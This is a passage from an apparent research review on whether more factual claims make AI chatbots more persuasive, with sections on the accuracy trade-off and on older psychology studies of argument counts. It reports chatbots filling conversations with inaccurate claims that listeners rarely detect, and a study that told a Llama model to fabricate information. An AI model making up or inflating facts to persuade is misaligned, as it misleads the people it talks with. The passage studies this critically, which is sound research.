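| No facts or reasoning | 7.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

If each claim added to persuasion, belief should have fallen more in groups with more claims. The bottom row fits this pattern, but the other three do not. The short replies had about a third fewer claims than the standard ones, yet belief fell slightly more after the short replies.

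The experiment was too small to settle the matter. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference from the standard version only if that difference was about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard version's effect. It would usually have missed a real loss of 2 or 3 points from having fewer claims.

Both alternative prompts also made the AI put much less effort into building rapport. If believers found the friendly passages tiresome, cutting them could have made up for the lost claims. The researchers' analysis gives little support to that idea, since they found that conversations with more rapport were neither more nor less persuasive after accounting for the AI's other strategies.

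Their second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, reduced the number of claims by more. Some participants had the usual three-round conversation, which averaged 42.6 claims. Others read a single message written for them, which averaged 18.8 claims. Compared with the control group, belief fell by 13.1 points after the conversation and 10.3 after the message. The message had about 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%) with 44% of the claims.

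That experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 4.6 points or more, so the 2.8-point gap is uncertain. Dropout may also explain some of the gap. About 5% of people in the conversation group left before giving a final rating, compared with under 1% of those who read the message. When the researchers counted everyone who left as unmoved, the gap shrank to about 2.2 points. People in the conversation group could also object and get an answer, which readers of the message could not, and this may have helped persuade them apart from the extra claims.

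Comparing individual conversations gives even less support to the idea that more claims cause more persuasion. Across 1,963 conversations from both experiments, each additional specific empirical claim was associated with almost no change in belief (interval −0.10 to 0.09 points). This comparison isn't randomized, so it could hide a real effect. For example, a stubborn believer who raises six objections will draw more facts out of the AI than someone who raises one, but may also be harder to persuade.

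Belief tended to fall more when the AI's first message rebutted the believer's own reasons more heavily. A one-standard-deviation increase in rebuttal was associated with a 4.9-point larger fall (interval 2.3 to 7.3), and heavier citation of sources and experts with a 3.2-point larger fall. Among the versions that used facts, more claims did not mean more rebuttal, and Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount.

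That seems plausible for conspiracy theories, where a believer often has one or two reasons that a chatbot can address directly. It may be less true of policies. The Dunmarsh resident's view of a 20 mph limit depends on her journey time, the number of injuries, the cost and what her neighbours want, so facts about several of these could each change her view a little.

### Words or claims?

Length is the most obvious rival explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which asking a model for different persuasive styles also changed how much it wrote, and warns that limiting the length can make the text less persuasive. If two prompts produce messages that differ in persuasiveness, the difference may therefore be partly due to length.

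*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied the maximum length of an AI's arguments and found that longer ones persuaded more. The listeners were other AI models, so the result may not carry over to people. It also doesn't show whether the number of claims caused the effect, since a longer argument has room for more facts, more reasoning and more answers to objections.

In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of words and the number of claims into the same statistical model and found that the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. Such a model estimates how persuasion varies with the number of claims when length stays the same. For example, if two persuaders each write 1,000 words, one with 15 claims and the other with 30, and the second changes people's views more, the number of words can't explain the difference.

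The result is somewhat stronger than it looks. A computer can count words exactly, but an automated claim count contains mistakes. Random mistakes in one measure usually make its association with the outcome look weaker, and make that of any related measure with fewer mistakes look stronger. The number of claims still predicted the outcome better than the number of words did.

The short replies in the conspiracy experiment support the same conclusion, since halving the word count did not detectably reduce their persuasive effect. But both results show only that word count is the weaker predictor. Relevance and choice of argument remain possible explanations.

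### What one more claim adds

The simplest way to estimate the value of a claim is to divide:

points per claim = difference in persuasive effect / difference in number of claims

This formula attributes the whole difference in persuasion between the two conversations to the number of claims. If other changes also increased persuasion, the result is too high, and if they reduced it, the result is too low. The table applies the formula to the main comparisons. These rates come from dividing the studies' averages, and none of the studies published them. The "per doubling" column assumes that going from 10 claims to 20 adds as much as going from 20 to 40.

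| Comparison | Claims | Gain, points | Per claim | Per doubling | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt, third *Science* experiment | 4.3 to 21.8 | 2.8 | 0.16 | 1.2 | Topics, sources, novelty |
| Uncapped AI instead of capped AI, 2026 contest | 12 to 37 | 4.2 | 0.17 | 2.6 | Length, speed |
| One message replaced by a dialogue, conspiracy beliefs | 18.8 to 42.6 | 2.8 | 0.12 | 2.4 | Length, chance to object |
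| Facts and reasoning allowed instead of barred, conspiracy beliefs | 7.1 to 26.2 | 7.2 | 0.38 | 3.8 | Reasoning, sources, tone |
| Standard replies instead of short ones, conspiracy beliefs | 17.7 to 26.2 | −2.7 | −0.32 | −4.8 | Length, rapport |

The rows are not on a common scale. Policy support may be easier to shift by a point than belief in a conspiracy, and the studies counted claims differently. The last row also shows that these rates are unstable when the gap in claims is small and the persuasive effects are uncertain.

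If each extra claim adds less than the one before, a single rate can't describe the whole range. There are some signs of such diminishing returns. In the 2025 experiments, where conversations averaged 5.6 claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found 0.30 points per claim across prompts. The cap in the 2026 contest implies 0.17 points per claim between 12 and 37 claims.

But the doubling rule exaggerates the slowdown. At 2.6 points per doubling, the 13th claim in a conversation would add 0.30 points and the 37th would add 0.10, which is reasonable. However, going from 5.6 claims to 6.6 would add about 0.6 points, twice what the 2025 experiments found. If one curve fits both studies, the gain per claim must shrink more slowly than the doubling rule predicts.

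The effect of each additional claim may not shrink at all over much of the range. In the third *Science* experiment, the debate prompt produced 8.5 more claims than the basic prompt, and average opinion was 1.1 points higher, or 0.13 points per claim. The information prompt produced 9 more claims than the debate prompt, and average opinion was another 1.7 points higher, or 0.19 points per claim. This is weak evidence against diminishing returns because the prompts also differed in other ways. The evidence for diminishing returns is also weak, because it relies on comparing studies with different models, policies and claim counts.

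The shape of the curve matters because it could help explain why claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possibilities that their data cannot separate:

- **Each claim adds a little.** Persuasion would then rise steadily, at least until people stopped reading.
- **More claims raise the chance of including the one that matters to this listener.** Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being that one. Twelve claims would then include it 46% of the time and 37 claims 85% of the time. Doubling again to 74 would raise the chance only to 98%, because most listeners would already have met the claim that moves them.
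- **People take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case.** The effect could then level off once the number looks large, and it would depend on how many claims people notice rather than how many there are.

### Could the conspiracy study have missed the effect?

The short replies had 8.5 fewer claims, which should have made them 1.4 points less persuasive at 0.17 points per claim, or 1.5 points less by the doubling rule. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so it would nearly always miss a loss this small. Its null result is therefore only weak evidence that the number of claims doesn't affect persuasion.

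The estimate is more informative than the power calculation suggests. The short replies were estimated to be 2.7 points more persuasive, with an interval from 1.5 points less persuasive to 6.9 points more. A loss of 1.4 or 1.5 points is therefore only just compatible with the data. An effect of 0.30 points per claim would have produced a loss of about 2.6 points, which is outside the interval.

The same argument makes it hard to attribute the fact-free chatbot's failure to its low claim count. If each claim it lost had reduced its effect by 0.38 points, the short replies should have lost 3.2 points, and even the doubling rule for that comparison implies a loss of 2.1. Both losses are outside the interval. Removing the evidence and reasoning seems to reduce persuasion much more than removing a third of the claims and keeping the rest of the case. The first few relevant facts may produce most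 of the effect, or the reasoning that connects them may matter more than any of them.

### An experiment that would isolate the number

Costello and colleagues call for experiments that vary the amount of evidence in finer steps, and separately from its selection, specificity and sourcing. Psychologists varied the number of arguments in written messages long before chatbots existed, but a live conversation is harder to control because the AI has to respond to whatever the participant writes.

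One way to do it would be to edit the AI's replies before the listener sees them:

1. The AI drafts each reply with as many relevant claims as it can fit.
2. A program deletes a random share of them, leaving about 10, 20 or 40 over the whole conversation. Because the choice is random, the remaining claims are as relevant on average as the deleted ones.
3. A second program rewrites every reply to the same length, perhaps 200 words, and sends it after the same delay. Six such replies have room for 40 claims, since the capped AI in the 2026 contest already fitted in about 3.4 per 100 words.
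4. The researchers vary the strength of the claims separately. Other people rate each claim on its own beforehand, and some groups receive mostly strong claims while others receive mostly weak ones.
5. They vary accuracy in the same way, with some groups receiving a fixed share of false claims and a full correction afterwards.
6. People who don't know which group a conversation belongs to count the claims in a sample, to check that the editing worked.

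In the third step, a reply with only two claims needs something else to fill the other 150 words. Suppose the Dunmarsh chatbot keeps the fact that collisions in Eastlow fell from 38 to 27. It could use the remaining space to explain why slower cars stop sooner, but then the group with fewer claims also gets better explanations. It could add pleasantries instead, but then that group gets a duller conversation. The experiment needs both versions. If 40 claims were more persuasive than the padded version but not the explained one, people would be responding to the amount of useful argument more than to the number of separate facts.

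The experiment would also need a lot of people. The second conspiracy experiment could detect a difference of 4.6 points with about 350 people in each group, and the number needed grows with the square of the precision. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points would therefore take roughly nine times as many, or about 3,300 people for each number of claims. The same participants can be used to compare strength and accuracy, because each comparison averages over the others. Testing whether adding a strong claim has more effect than adding a weak one would take more people. If that difference were also 1.5 points, the test would need about four times as many people as a simple comparison of two numbers of claims, or around 26,000 in total. The *Science* study collected almost 77,000 sets of answers, so a test on this scale is expensive but possible.

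## Do more claims mean less accurate claims, and do listeners notice?

Chatbots that made more claims usually got a larger share of them wrong, and listeners hardly noticed. In the third *Science* experiment, the information prompt lowered the share of accurate claims for all four commercial chatbots, in the worst case from 73% to 45%. But more claims don't have to mean lower accuracy. A newer model got about 96% of its claims right under the same prompt, although it made far fewer claims per conversation than the least accurate chatbots.

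### Which changes lowered accuracy

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues counted 81% of claims as accurate (scores above 50 out of 100), and the average score was 77. Accuracy varied widely between models and prompts. For example, the share of GPT-4.5's claims counted as accurate fell from 70% to 56% under the information prompt in the second experiment, and from 82% to 72% in the third.

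The table sets the change in accuracy beside the changes in claims and persuasion.

| Change | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect, points | Share of claims rated accurate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of other prompts, March 2025 GPT-4o | +18.4 | +3.5 | −16.2 |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 GPT-4o | +7.8 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward-model selection, Llama models | +1.15 | +2.3 | −2.2 |
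| Fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.42 | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| Largest open model instead of smallest | not reported | +7.5 | +33.4 |

The first three rows fit the paper's warning that the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate, but the last two do not. Fine-tuning added a few claims and accuracy rose, probably because many of the training conversations came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the Llama models that learned to imitate it. Larger open models were more persuasive and more accurate, gaining about 5 percentage points in accuracy for each tenfold increase in training computation. Among models that their own developers had post-trained, size made no clear difference. The share of claims that were wrong was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

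In the most persuasive conditions, 30% of claims were rated inaccurate (29.7% in the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues), nearly twice the average of 16%. That average is lower than the 19% implied by the overall figure, probably because this analysis left out the set of conversations that included the very small models.

The number of inaccurate claims rose more than their percentage did, because the total number of claims also rose. Conversations in the most persuasive conditions averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. That is over seven times as many as in the average conversation, which contained about one. The number of accurate claims also more than tripled, from about 5 to 16.

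### Do chatbots run out of good facts?

David Rand, who co-wrote the *Science* study, told Science News that a chatbot that has to supply many facts will eventually run out of good ones and fill its "fact quota" with worse ones. Suppose there are 15 well-documented facts in favour of a 20 mph limit in Dunmarsh. A chatbot that makes eight claims can choose the best of these, but one that makes 25 has to find ten more, and it may misremember a figure from another town or invent a survey.

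If that is right, the extra claims from the information prompt should be less accurate than the claims a chatbot makes anyway, and the gap should widen as the total number of claims grows. The published averages allow a rough check. The last three columns below are approximate because they come from multiplying each chatbot's average number of claims in the third experiment by its average accuracy.

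| Chatbot | Accurate, other prompts | Accurate, information prompt | Accurate claims, information prompt | Inaccurate claims, information prompt | Share of the extra claims that were inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 90% | 84% | 9 | 2 | 17% |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 72% | 16 | 6 | 34% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 78% | 62% | 17 | 11 | 46% |
| Grok-3 | 73% | 45% | 16 | 19 | 72% |

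The pattern fits Rand's explanation surprisingly well. The three chatbots with the most claims made between 22 and 35 per conversation, but each made only 16 or 17 accurate ones. Almost all the claims Grok-3 made beyond GPT-4.5's total were wrong. Sixteen is not a fixed limit, however, since GPT-4.5 made only about 12 accurate claims under the same prompt in the second experiment.

A shortage of facts can't be the whole explanation either. Under the other prompts, Grok-3 made only 13 claims per conversation and still got more than a quarter of them wrong, so it was making errors well before it could have run out of facts. Some models are also less accurate than others at similar volumes. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o made 11 claims under the information prompt and was more accurate than the March 2025 version was with 9 claims under the other prompts.

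The information prompt also changes the kind of claim a model makes, because it leads the model to cite specific studies and little-known facts. A model is more likely to get a detail wrong in an obscure study than in a famous one, even if it cites only one study. Researchers could separate this explanation from the quota explanation by keeping the information prompt and telling the chatbot to make 5, 15 or 30 claims. If accuracy were just as low at 5 claims, the cause would be the obscurity of the facts, not their number.

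### Do the false claims help to persuade?

Persuasive chatbots may make more errors because false claims persuade people, or the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Rand favours the second explanation and told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information in some conversations. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.5 percentage points. The persuasive effect changed by −0.7 points (interval −1.7 to 0.3), so the instruction to fabricate gave the model little or no advantage.

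This is weaker evidence about the effect of false claims, because the instruction barely changed their number. The fact-checking model still rated 73% of claims accurate, a drop of 2.5 percentage points, which is one extra false claim in every four conversations of ten claims each. Even if a false claim were twice as persuasive as a true one, an experiment of this size would be unlikely to detect the difference. The test therefore doesn't support a Science News subheading that AIs are equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie.

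The researchers also compared all the conditions in each experiment and found that those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. When the total stays the same, one more inaccurate claim means one fewer accurate claim, so the comparison estimates what happens when a false claim replaces a true one. In two of the four sets of conversations, this replacement was associated with significantly less persuasion.

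In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with about 0.01 points more. Inaccuracy may not explain this difference, because the errors weren't randomly assigned and many came from Grok-3, which may have been less persuasive for other reasons. In the second experiment, the estimates were 0.49 points for an accurate claim and 0.14 for an inaccurate one, a difference that could be due to chance.

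In the 2026 contest, by contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. When they repeated their comparison of 13 kinds of persuader using only the accurate claims, the number of claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasive effect, down from 89% when they counted all claims. If false claims had no effect, leaving them out should have improved the prediction. They conclude that the number of claims seems to matter whether or not the claims are accurate.

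That conclusion is plausible, but the drop from 89% to 75% is limited evidence for it. With only 13 kinds of persuader, one or two unusual AI models could produce a difference of that size. The count of accurate claims also contains more measurement error than the total, because a program has to judge each claim's accuracy as well as find it. That extra error could weaken the prediction even if false claims had no effect.

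Together, the two studies make it unlikely that false claims persuade better than true ones, but their results differ on whether false claims persuade equally well or much less.

### What listeners noticed

After the conversations in the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues asked listeners whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The listeners' answers were only weakly correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in how far people felt lied to.

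The true link may be somewhat stronger than measured, because many human persuaders made only three or four claims, so a single error by the fact-checking program could change their share of inaccurate claims by 25 percentage points or more. Also, the question was about dishonesty, and a listener who spots a wrong figure may think it was an honest mistake. Still, a second result suggests that most errors went unnoticed. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot.

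In the *Science* study, under the information prompt, people who talked to Grok-3 rated how much they had learned at 74.8 out of 100, though more than half of its claims were inaccurate. People who talked to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave a slightly lower rating, 72.5, though 84% of its claims were accurate. Such ratings show that the conversation felt informative, but they are poor evidence that people know more than they did before.

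This failure is unsurprising when the facts are new to the listener. The Dunmarsh resident has no memory to check Eastlow's collision figure against. She might catch a false claim about her own street, but there is little reason for the chatbot to discuss it. Looking up the Eastlow figure would interrupt the conversation, and the participants had no particular reason to do so.

Whether people feel deceived may depend more on what they know about the persuader's motives than on how accurate its claims are. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, some participants learned beforehand that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. They felt slightly more deceived than the others, averaging 2.0 on a seven-point scale compared with about 1.8. Yet what they read was almost as accurate, at 95.2% compared with 96.3% for the group told nothing about the chatbot.

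### Errors on the political right and left

In their election experiments, Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. The political scientist Lisa Argyle, quoted by Science News, considers such biased and persuasive fabrications a threat to the legitimacy of democratic government. A model can produce false claims without being instructed to deceive.

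The difference could have at least three causes. The models may have learned from text in which false claims about politics more often favoured the right. The right-leaning candidates that year may have had fewer well-documented facts on their side. Or the fact-checking may lean left, if the checking model or the websites it finds treat doubtful claims from the two sides differently. Fact-checkers from both political camps could test the third possibility by rating the same claims without knowing which chatbot made them.

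The right-leaning chatbots were less accurate, but this did not obviously make them less persuasive. In the American experiment, conducted before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's voters almost 4 points towards him, while one supporting Harris moved Trump's voters about 2.3 points towards her. The two chatbots addressed different audiences about different candidates, so the gap doesn't show that errors helped, but the result does suggest that Harris voters weren't reliably discounting inaccurate claims.

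### Is the trade-off disappearing in newer models?

The best evidence from a newer model comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who checked the claims of GPT-5.6 Terra with the same procedure as the *Science* study and found 95.7% of them accurate (interval 95.3% to 96.1%). In three-quarters of the conversations that contained any claims, every claim was rated accurate. The chatbot was also persuasive. In the group that received no information about the chatbot, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points between the start and the end. That figure is not directly comparable with the *Science* study's effects, because every group had a persuading chatbot and the researchers had picked policies on which people had proved easy to persuade.

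Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that newer models may be able to supply more information without losing as much accuracy. They base this on claims per message, but for a quota of facts the total per conversation matters more. Their chatbot, GPT-5.6 Terra, made only about 8.5 claims per conversation, fewer than any of the four commercial chatbots made under the information prompt in the third *Science* experiment. The closest of those four, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, made 10.9 claims and got 84% right. GPT-5.6 Terra was clearly more accurate at a similar volume, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment doesn't show how accurate it would be with 28 or 35 claims.

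The unconstrained AI in the 2026 contest did make that many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues report that some of the six models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Making many claims therefore seems to reduce accuracy more in some current models than in others.

Neither study shows whether asking a newer model for facts still makes it less accurate, because both used the information prompt in every political conversation with a persuading AI. GPT-5.6 Terra might be 99% accurate when simply told to persuade, so there could still be a small trade-off. Running the same model with both prompts on the same policies would answer the question.

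### What it means for a claim to pass

All these percentages depend on where the researchers drew the line between accurate and inaccurate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr published enough detail to show how much the line matters:

| Score from the fact-checking model | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 70.0% |
| 51 to 89 | 25.7% |
| Exactly 50 | 2.2% |
| Below 50 | 2.1% |

The chatbot was 95.7% accurate when claims had to score above 50 to count as accurate. Its accuracy would be 97.9% if a score of exactly 50 also counted, and 70.0% if claims needed at least 90. Under the above-50 threshold, a claim that is roughly right but exaggerated may pass with a score of 60 and count the same as one that is exactly right.

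A score of exactly 50 probably often means the model found no clear evidence either way. Treating such claims as inaccurate groups unverifiable statements with false ones. This could exaggerate the trade-off, because a prompt that asks for little-known facts will produce more claims that a web search can't confirm.

It probably doesn't explain the whole trade-off. The average score for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell 14.9 points under the information prompt, from 73.5 to 58.6. If 16% of its claims had dropped from 90 to 50 and nothing else had changed, the average would have fallen by only about 6.5 points. Either many claims scored well below 50, or the claims that passed also scored lower than before.

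Human judgement is also an imperfect standard, since the two professional fact-checkers who helped validate the procedure often disagreed, with a correlation of 0.67 between their accuracy scores. The results also shifted between experiments. The same August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 80% accurate in the second *Science* experiment and 89% accurate in the third, though both drew on the same list of policies. GPT-4.5 rose from 70% to 81%. Something about the conversations or the checking must have changed, so differences of a few percentage points mean little unless they come from the same experiment.

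The procedure checks each claim separately, so even a perfect score would not show that the listener had received a fair account. If Eastlow's collision figures were correct but the chatbot left out a bypass that opened the same year, the claim would pass, and the Dunmarsh resident would still overestimate what the limit had achieved.

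## What did earlier research find about the number of arguments?

Adding arguments usually makes a message more persuasive if the extra ones are good, or if readers aren't thinking hard about it. But weak arguments can make strong ones less persuasive, and in some settings a long list persuades no better than a short one. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with short written messages, and many of the readers were students.

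The experiments below counted arguments, not fact-checkable claims. An argument is a reason for a conclusion, and it may contain several claims or none. The chatbot's longer pitch to the Dunmarsh resident has ten claims but about five arguments: the roads are dangerous for children, the limit worked in Eastlow, the delay is short, the signs cost the town nothing, and local people approve. At that ratio, the 37 claims in an average conversation with the unconstrained AI of the 2026 contest would be about 18 arguments, and none of these experiments used more than ten.

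### Careful and shallow thinking

The best-known theory of when the number of arguments matters is the elaboration likelihood model of the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. Elaboration is how carefully a person thinks about the content of a message. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986) describes it as a continuum from no thought about the arguments to close examination of every one.

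When people think carefully about a message, they take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. They compare the arguments with what they already know, and their opinion moves if their own thoughts about the message are mostly favourable. When people give the message little thought, they take the peripheral route and rely on a cue, a simple feature that lets them judge the message without examining it. Petty and Cacioppo list the speaker's expertise, the speaker's looks and the number of arguments as possible cues.

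How far along the continuum someone goes depends on motivation and ability. People think harder when the issue affects them, when they feel responsible for the outcome, or when they enjoy thinking. They are better able to think hard when they know something about the topic, can follow the message and have no distractions. The Dunmarsh resident drives home on the affected streets, so she has a motive to think about a 20 mph limit. If she knows nothing about road safety, she may still have to rely on cues.

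According to the model, opinions changed through careful thought last longer, predict behaviour better and resist opposing arguments better than those changed by a cue.

The model is hard to test by counting claims, because it allows the same variable to work in several ways. A chatbot's claims could persuade because they are good reasons or because there are many of them, and their number could also change how carefully the listener thinks. Claim volume would predict persuasion in all three cases, so researchers have to vary the strength of the arguments as well as their number to tell the cases apart.

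### Three arguments or nine

Petty and Cacioppo varied the number of arguments in two experiments published in 1984. In one, students read a case for making undergraduates pass a comprehensive exam. The message contained either three or nine arguments, which were either all strong or all weak. To vary personal relevance, the researchers told some students that the exam might start the next year and others that it might start in ten years, long after they would have left.

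Catapano (2023), in *15 reasons you should read this article!*, summarizes the results, which the table below sets out.

| When the exam would start | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| In ten years (low relevance) | Nine persuaded more than three | Nine persuaded more than three |
| Next year (high relevance) | Nine persuaded more than three | Nine persuaded less than three |

Students who would never take the exam seem to have treated a long list of arguments as a sign of a good case. Nine weak arguments persuaded them more than three strong ones. Students who might have to take it read more closely, so extra arguments persuaded them only when those arguments were strong.

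In the other experiment, students read three strong arguments, three weak ones, or all six. All six persuaded students more than either set of three when the issue had little relevance to them, but no more than the three strong ones alone when it mattered to them.

How far this applies to facts depends on what "weak" meant. *“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) quotes one of the weak arguments, that requiring exams of graduate students but not undergraduates is like racial discrimination. A strong one was that the exams would earn the university the top rating from a national accrediting board. The weak argument is almost absurd, and a reader might reasonably conclude that its author is a poor judge of everything else. Chatbots rarely argue like this, and their weak claims are more likely to be minor or slightly off the point.

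Petty and Cacioppo chose their strong and weak arguments by how readers responded to them in advance, not by whether they were true, so an invented statistic could count as strong. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* adds that such materials mix strength (roughly, how likely the promised result seems) with valence (roughly, how good it would be). Someone may reject a weak argument because she doubts the result, or because she expects it but doesn't care about it.

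Not every experiment has found this pattern. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes an experiment that again compared three arguments with nine, and made the topic matter to some students by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. These students felt more involved, but neither involvement nor the number of arguments had a significant effect. The arguments were of moderate quality, so they may have neither put careful readers off nor persuaded them. The researchers suspected that mentioning a final exam made everyone read carefully.

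### Does length signal strength?

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory, in which people who don't want to spend much effort on a message use heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "experts are usually right" and "length implies strength". People could learn the second rule from experience if good cases tend to come with more detail.

Chaiken's own early results fit this second rule poorly. In the first experiment of *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), students read an interview in which a university administrator argued that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night, or that the university should switch to three terms. He gave two or six arguments and came across as likable or unlikable. Some students expected to discuss the topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it.

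Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability made no difference. Students who didn't expect to discuss it were persuaded more by the likable administrator, regardless of the number of arguments.

The number of arguments therefore influenced careful readers but not careless ones, whereas in the 1984 study it swayed careless readers even when the arguments were weak. The two results are compatible if careless readers use whichever cue is most obvious. Chaiken's administrator either praised or insulted students before he started arguing, and this may have been so obvious that careless readers didn't notice whether he gave two arguments or six.

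Chaiken also varied the number of arguments in an unusually clean way. The short messages contained two arguments drawn at random from the six in the long ones, so the extra arguments were as good on average as the rest. The result for careful readers is therefore some of the best early evidence that additional arguments persuade people who are paying attention, although the long messages also had more words.

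Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, varied the length of the arguments but not their number. They asked 120 students to list facts they believed about protecting the environment and things they had done to protect it. One or two weeks later, the students read a case against environmental protection. Every version had three arguments, either strong or weak. The long arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones about 77, but both gave essentially the same information.

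The researchers measured opinion on a 15-point scale, on which a higher number meant less support for protecting the environment. The average before the message was 2.2. Among students who had listed the fewest facts and actions, opinion afterwards was about 5.4 with the long message and 3.9 with the short one. Among those who had listed the most, the figures were 3.5 and 3.4, so length made almost no difference. These students responded instead to the strength of the arguments, averaging 4.0 after the strong ones and 2.8 after the weak ones.

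Like the other students, those who had listed little rated the strong messages as far more valid than the weak ones, but the strong messages did not change their opinions any more than the weak ones did. If chatbot users behave the same way, asking them whether the arguments were good will not show whether the quality of the arguments persuaded them.

The groups were small, with 8 to 14 students in each combination, and the test of whether length affects less knowledgeable people more did not reach statistical significance. The researchers also could not assign knowledge at random. The actions students listed predicted their resistance better than the facts did, so the students who ignored length may have been more committed to the environment as well as better informed.

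Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) question whether there are two routes to persuasion. On their view, people treat both cues and arguments as evidence for a conclusion, and differ only in how much evidence they work through. Counting arguments is then a rough kind of reasoning. Someone who can give nine reasons for a speed limit probably has a better case than someone who can give only two, at least if neither has made them up.

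### Adding and averaging

Neither theory specifies how several arguments combine into one opinion. The simplest possibility is that their effects add up. Calder, Insko and Yandell found a pattern like this in 1974, when they had people act as jurors and read one, four or seven prosecution arguments and one, four or seven defence arguments. The defendant seemed guiltier to them when the prosecution had more arguments and less guilty when the defence had more.

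Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed persuasive arguments theory in the 1970s to explain why groups often become more extreme after a discussion. They assumed that every issue has a pool of possible arguments and that each person knows only some of them. A discussion exposes people to new arguments, and their opinions shift depending on how many they hear and how valid those arguments seem. Under this theory, adding arguments helps persuade a listener only if the arguments are new to her, because her opinion already reflects the ones she knows. This is close to the idea that chatbots persuade by informing people.

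Norman Anderson's information integration theory allows for another possibility, which is that people average. In the averaging version, each piece of information has a value (*s*), which is the opinion it supports, and a weight (*w*), which is how much it counts. The opinion a person already holds enters the average too, as *s*₀ with weight *w*₀:

opinion = (*w*₀*s*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₀ + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

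The Dunmarsh resident's opinion starts at 40 out of 100 and has a weight of 3 because she has held it for a while. Each claim has a weight of 1. Strong claims have a value of 90, moderate ones 70 and weak ones 50. For comparison, the adding column in the table assumes that a strong claim raises her opinion by 6 points, a moderate one by 3 and a weak one by 1. All these numbers are invented.

| Claims she hears | Opinion if she adds | Opinion if she averages |
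|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Three strong | 58 | 65 |
| Three strong and three weak | 61 | 60 |
| Three strong and three moderate | 67 | 67 |
| Six strong | 76 | 73 |

If she adds, three weak claims on top of three strong ones raise her opinion from 58 to 61. If she averages, the weak claims lower it from 65 to 60, even though they too favour the speed limit. Averaging would have raised her opinion from 40 to 45 if she had heard only the weak claims.

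In the averaging formula, a new claim pulls her opinion towards the claim's own value, so it raises her opinion if that value is higher than her current opinion and lowers it if the value is lower. The next claim therefore has to be stronger to help when the case so far is already strong. Each claim also pulls less than the one before, because the total weight in the denominator keeps growing.

Even under averaging, fewer claims are not always better. Six strong claims persuade more than three because the additional ones further outweigh the reader's initial opinion. A study in which more arguments persuade more could therefore fit either adding or averaging, and researchers can tell the two rules apart only by using arguments of unequal strength.

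### When weaker arguments dilute strong ones

Weaver and colleagues used real public campaigns to test arguments of unequal strength. They took lists of ten reasons to do something, cut each list to its few strongest reasons, and compared the short and long versions.

In the first study, 34 smokers read either an official American list of ten reasons to quit or only its two strongest. The full list included serious reasons, such as heart attacks, and milder ones, such as better-smelling clothes. On a seven-point scale, smokers who read two reasons rated their inclination to quit at 5.4, compared with 3.9 for those who read all ten. In a second study, 107 students read either ten reasons to vote or only three. The short list led to a stronger intention to vote, with an average rating of 6.3 compared with 5.5 for the full list.

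People who design such lists don't expect this. When Weaver and colleagues asked 34 other people to choose a version for an anti-smoking campaign, 88% picked the one with ten reasons. The researchers call this the presenter's paradox, in which people add up the strength of the reasons when making a case but average it when judging one.

The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. The samples were small, only about 5% to 7% of the students invited to the voting and exercise surveys took part, and several results barely reached significance. The wording of one question in the smoking study could also have led people to average the consequences. It asked how serious "these consequences" were, and adding smelly clothes to the list lowers the average seriousness. The question about quitting doesn't have this problem, so its result is more convincing.

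A third study, on reasons to exercise, links dilution to careful thinking. Among students who enjoy thinking, three reasons produced a stronger intention to exercise than ten did (5.0 compared with 3.7). Among those who enjoy it less, ten reasons produced a slightly stronger intention, though chance could explain that difference. People may therefore average the reasons mainly when they read each one closely.

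In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) found both patterns in experiments in Germany. Participants read one strong argument for a local project, three weak ones, or all four, and rated the project on a five-point scale.

| Project | Weak arguments only | Strong argument only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 3.49 | 3.88 | 4.22 |
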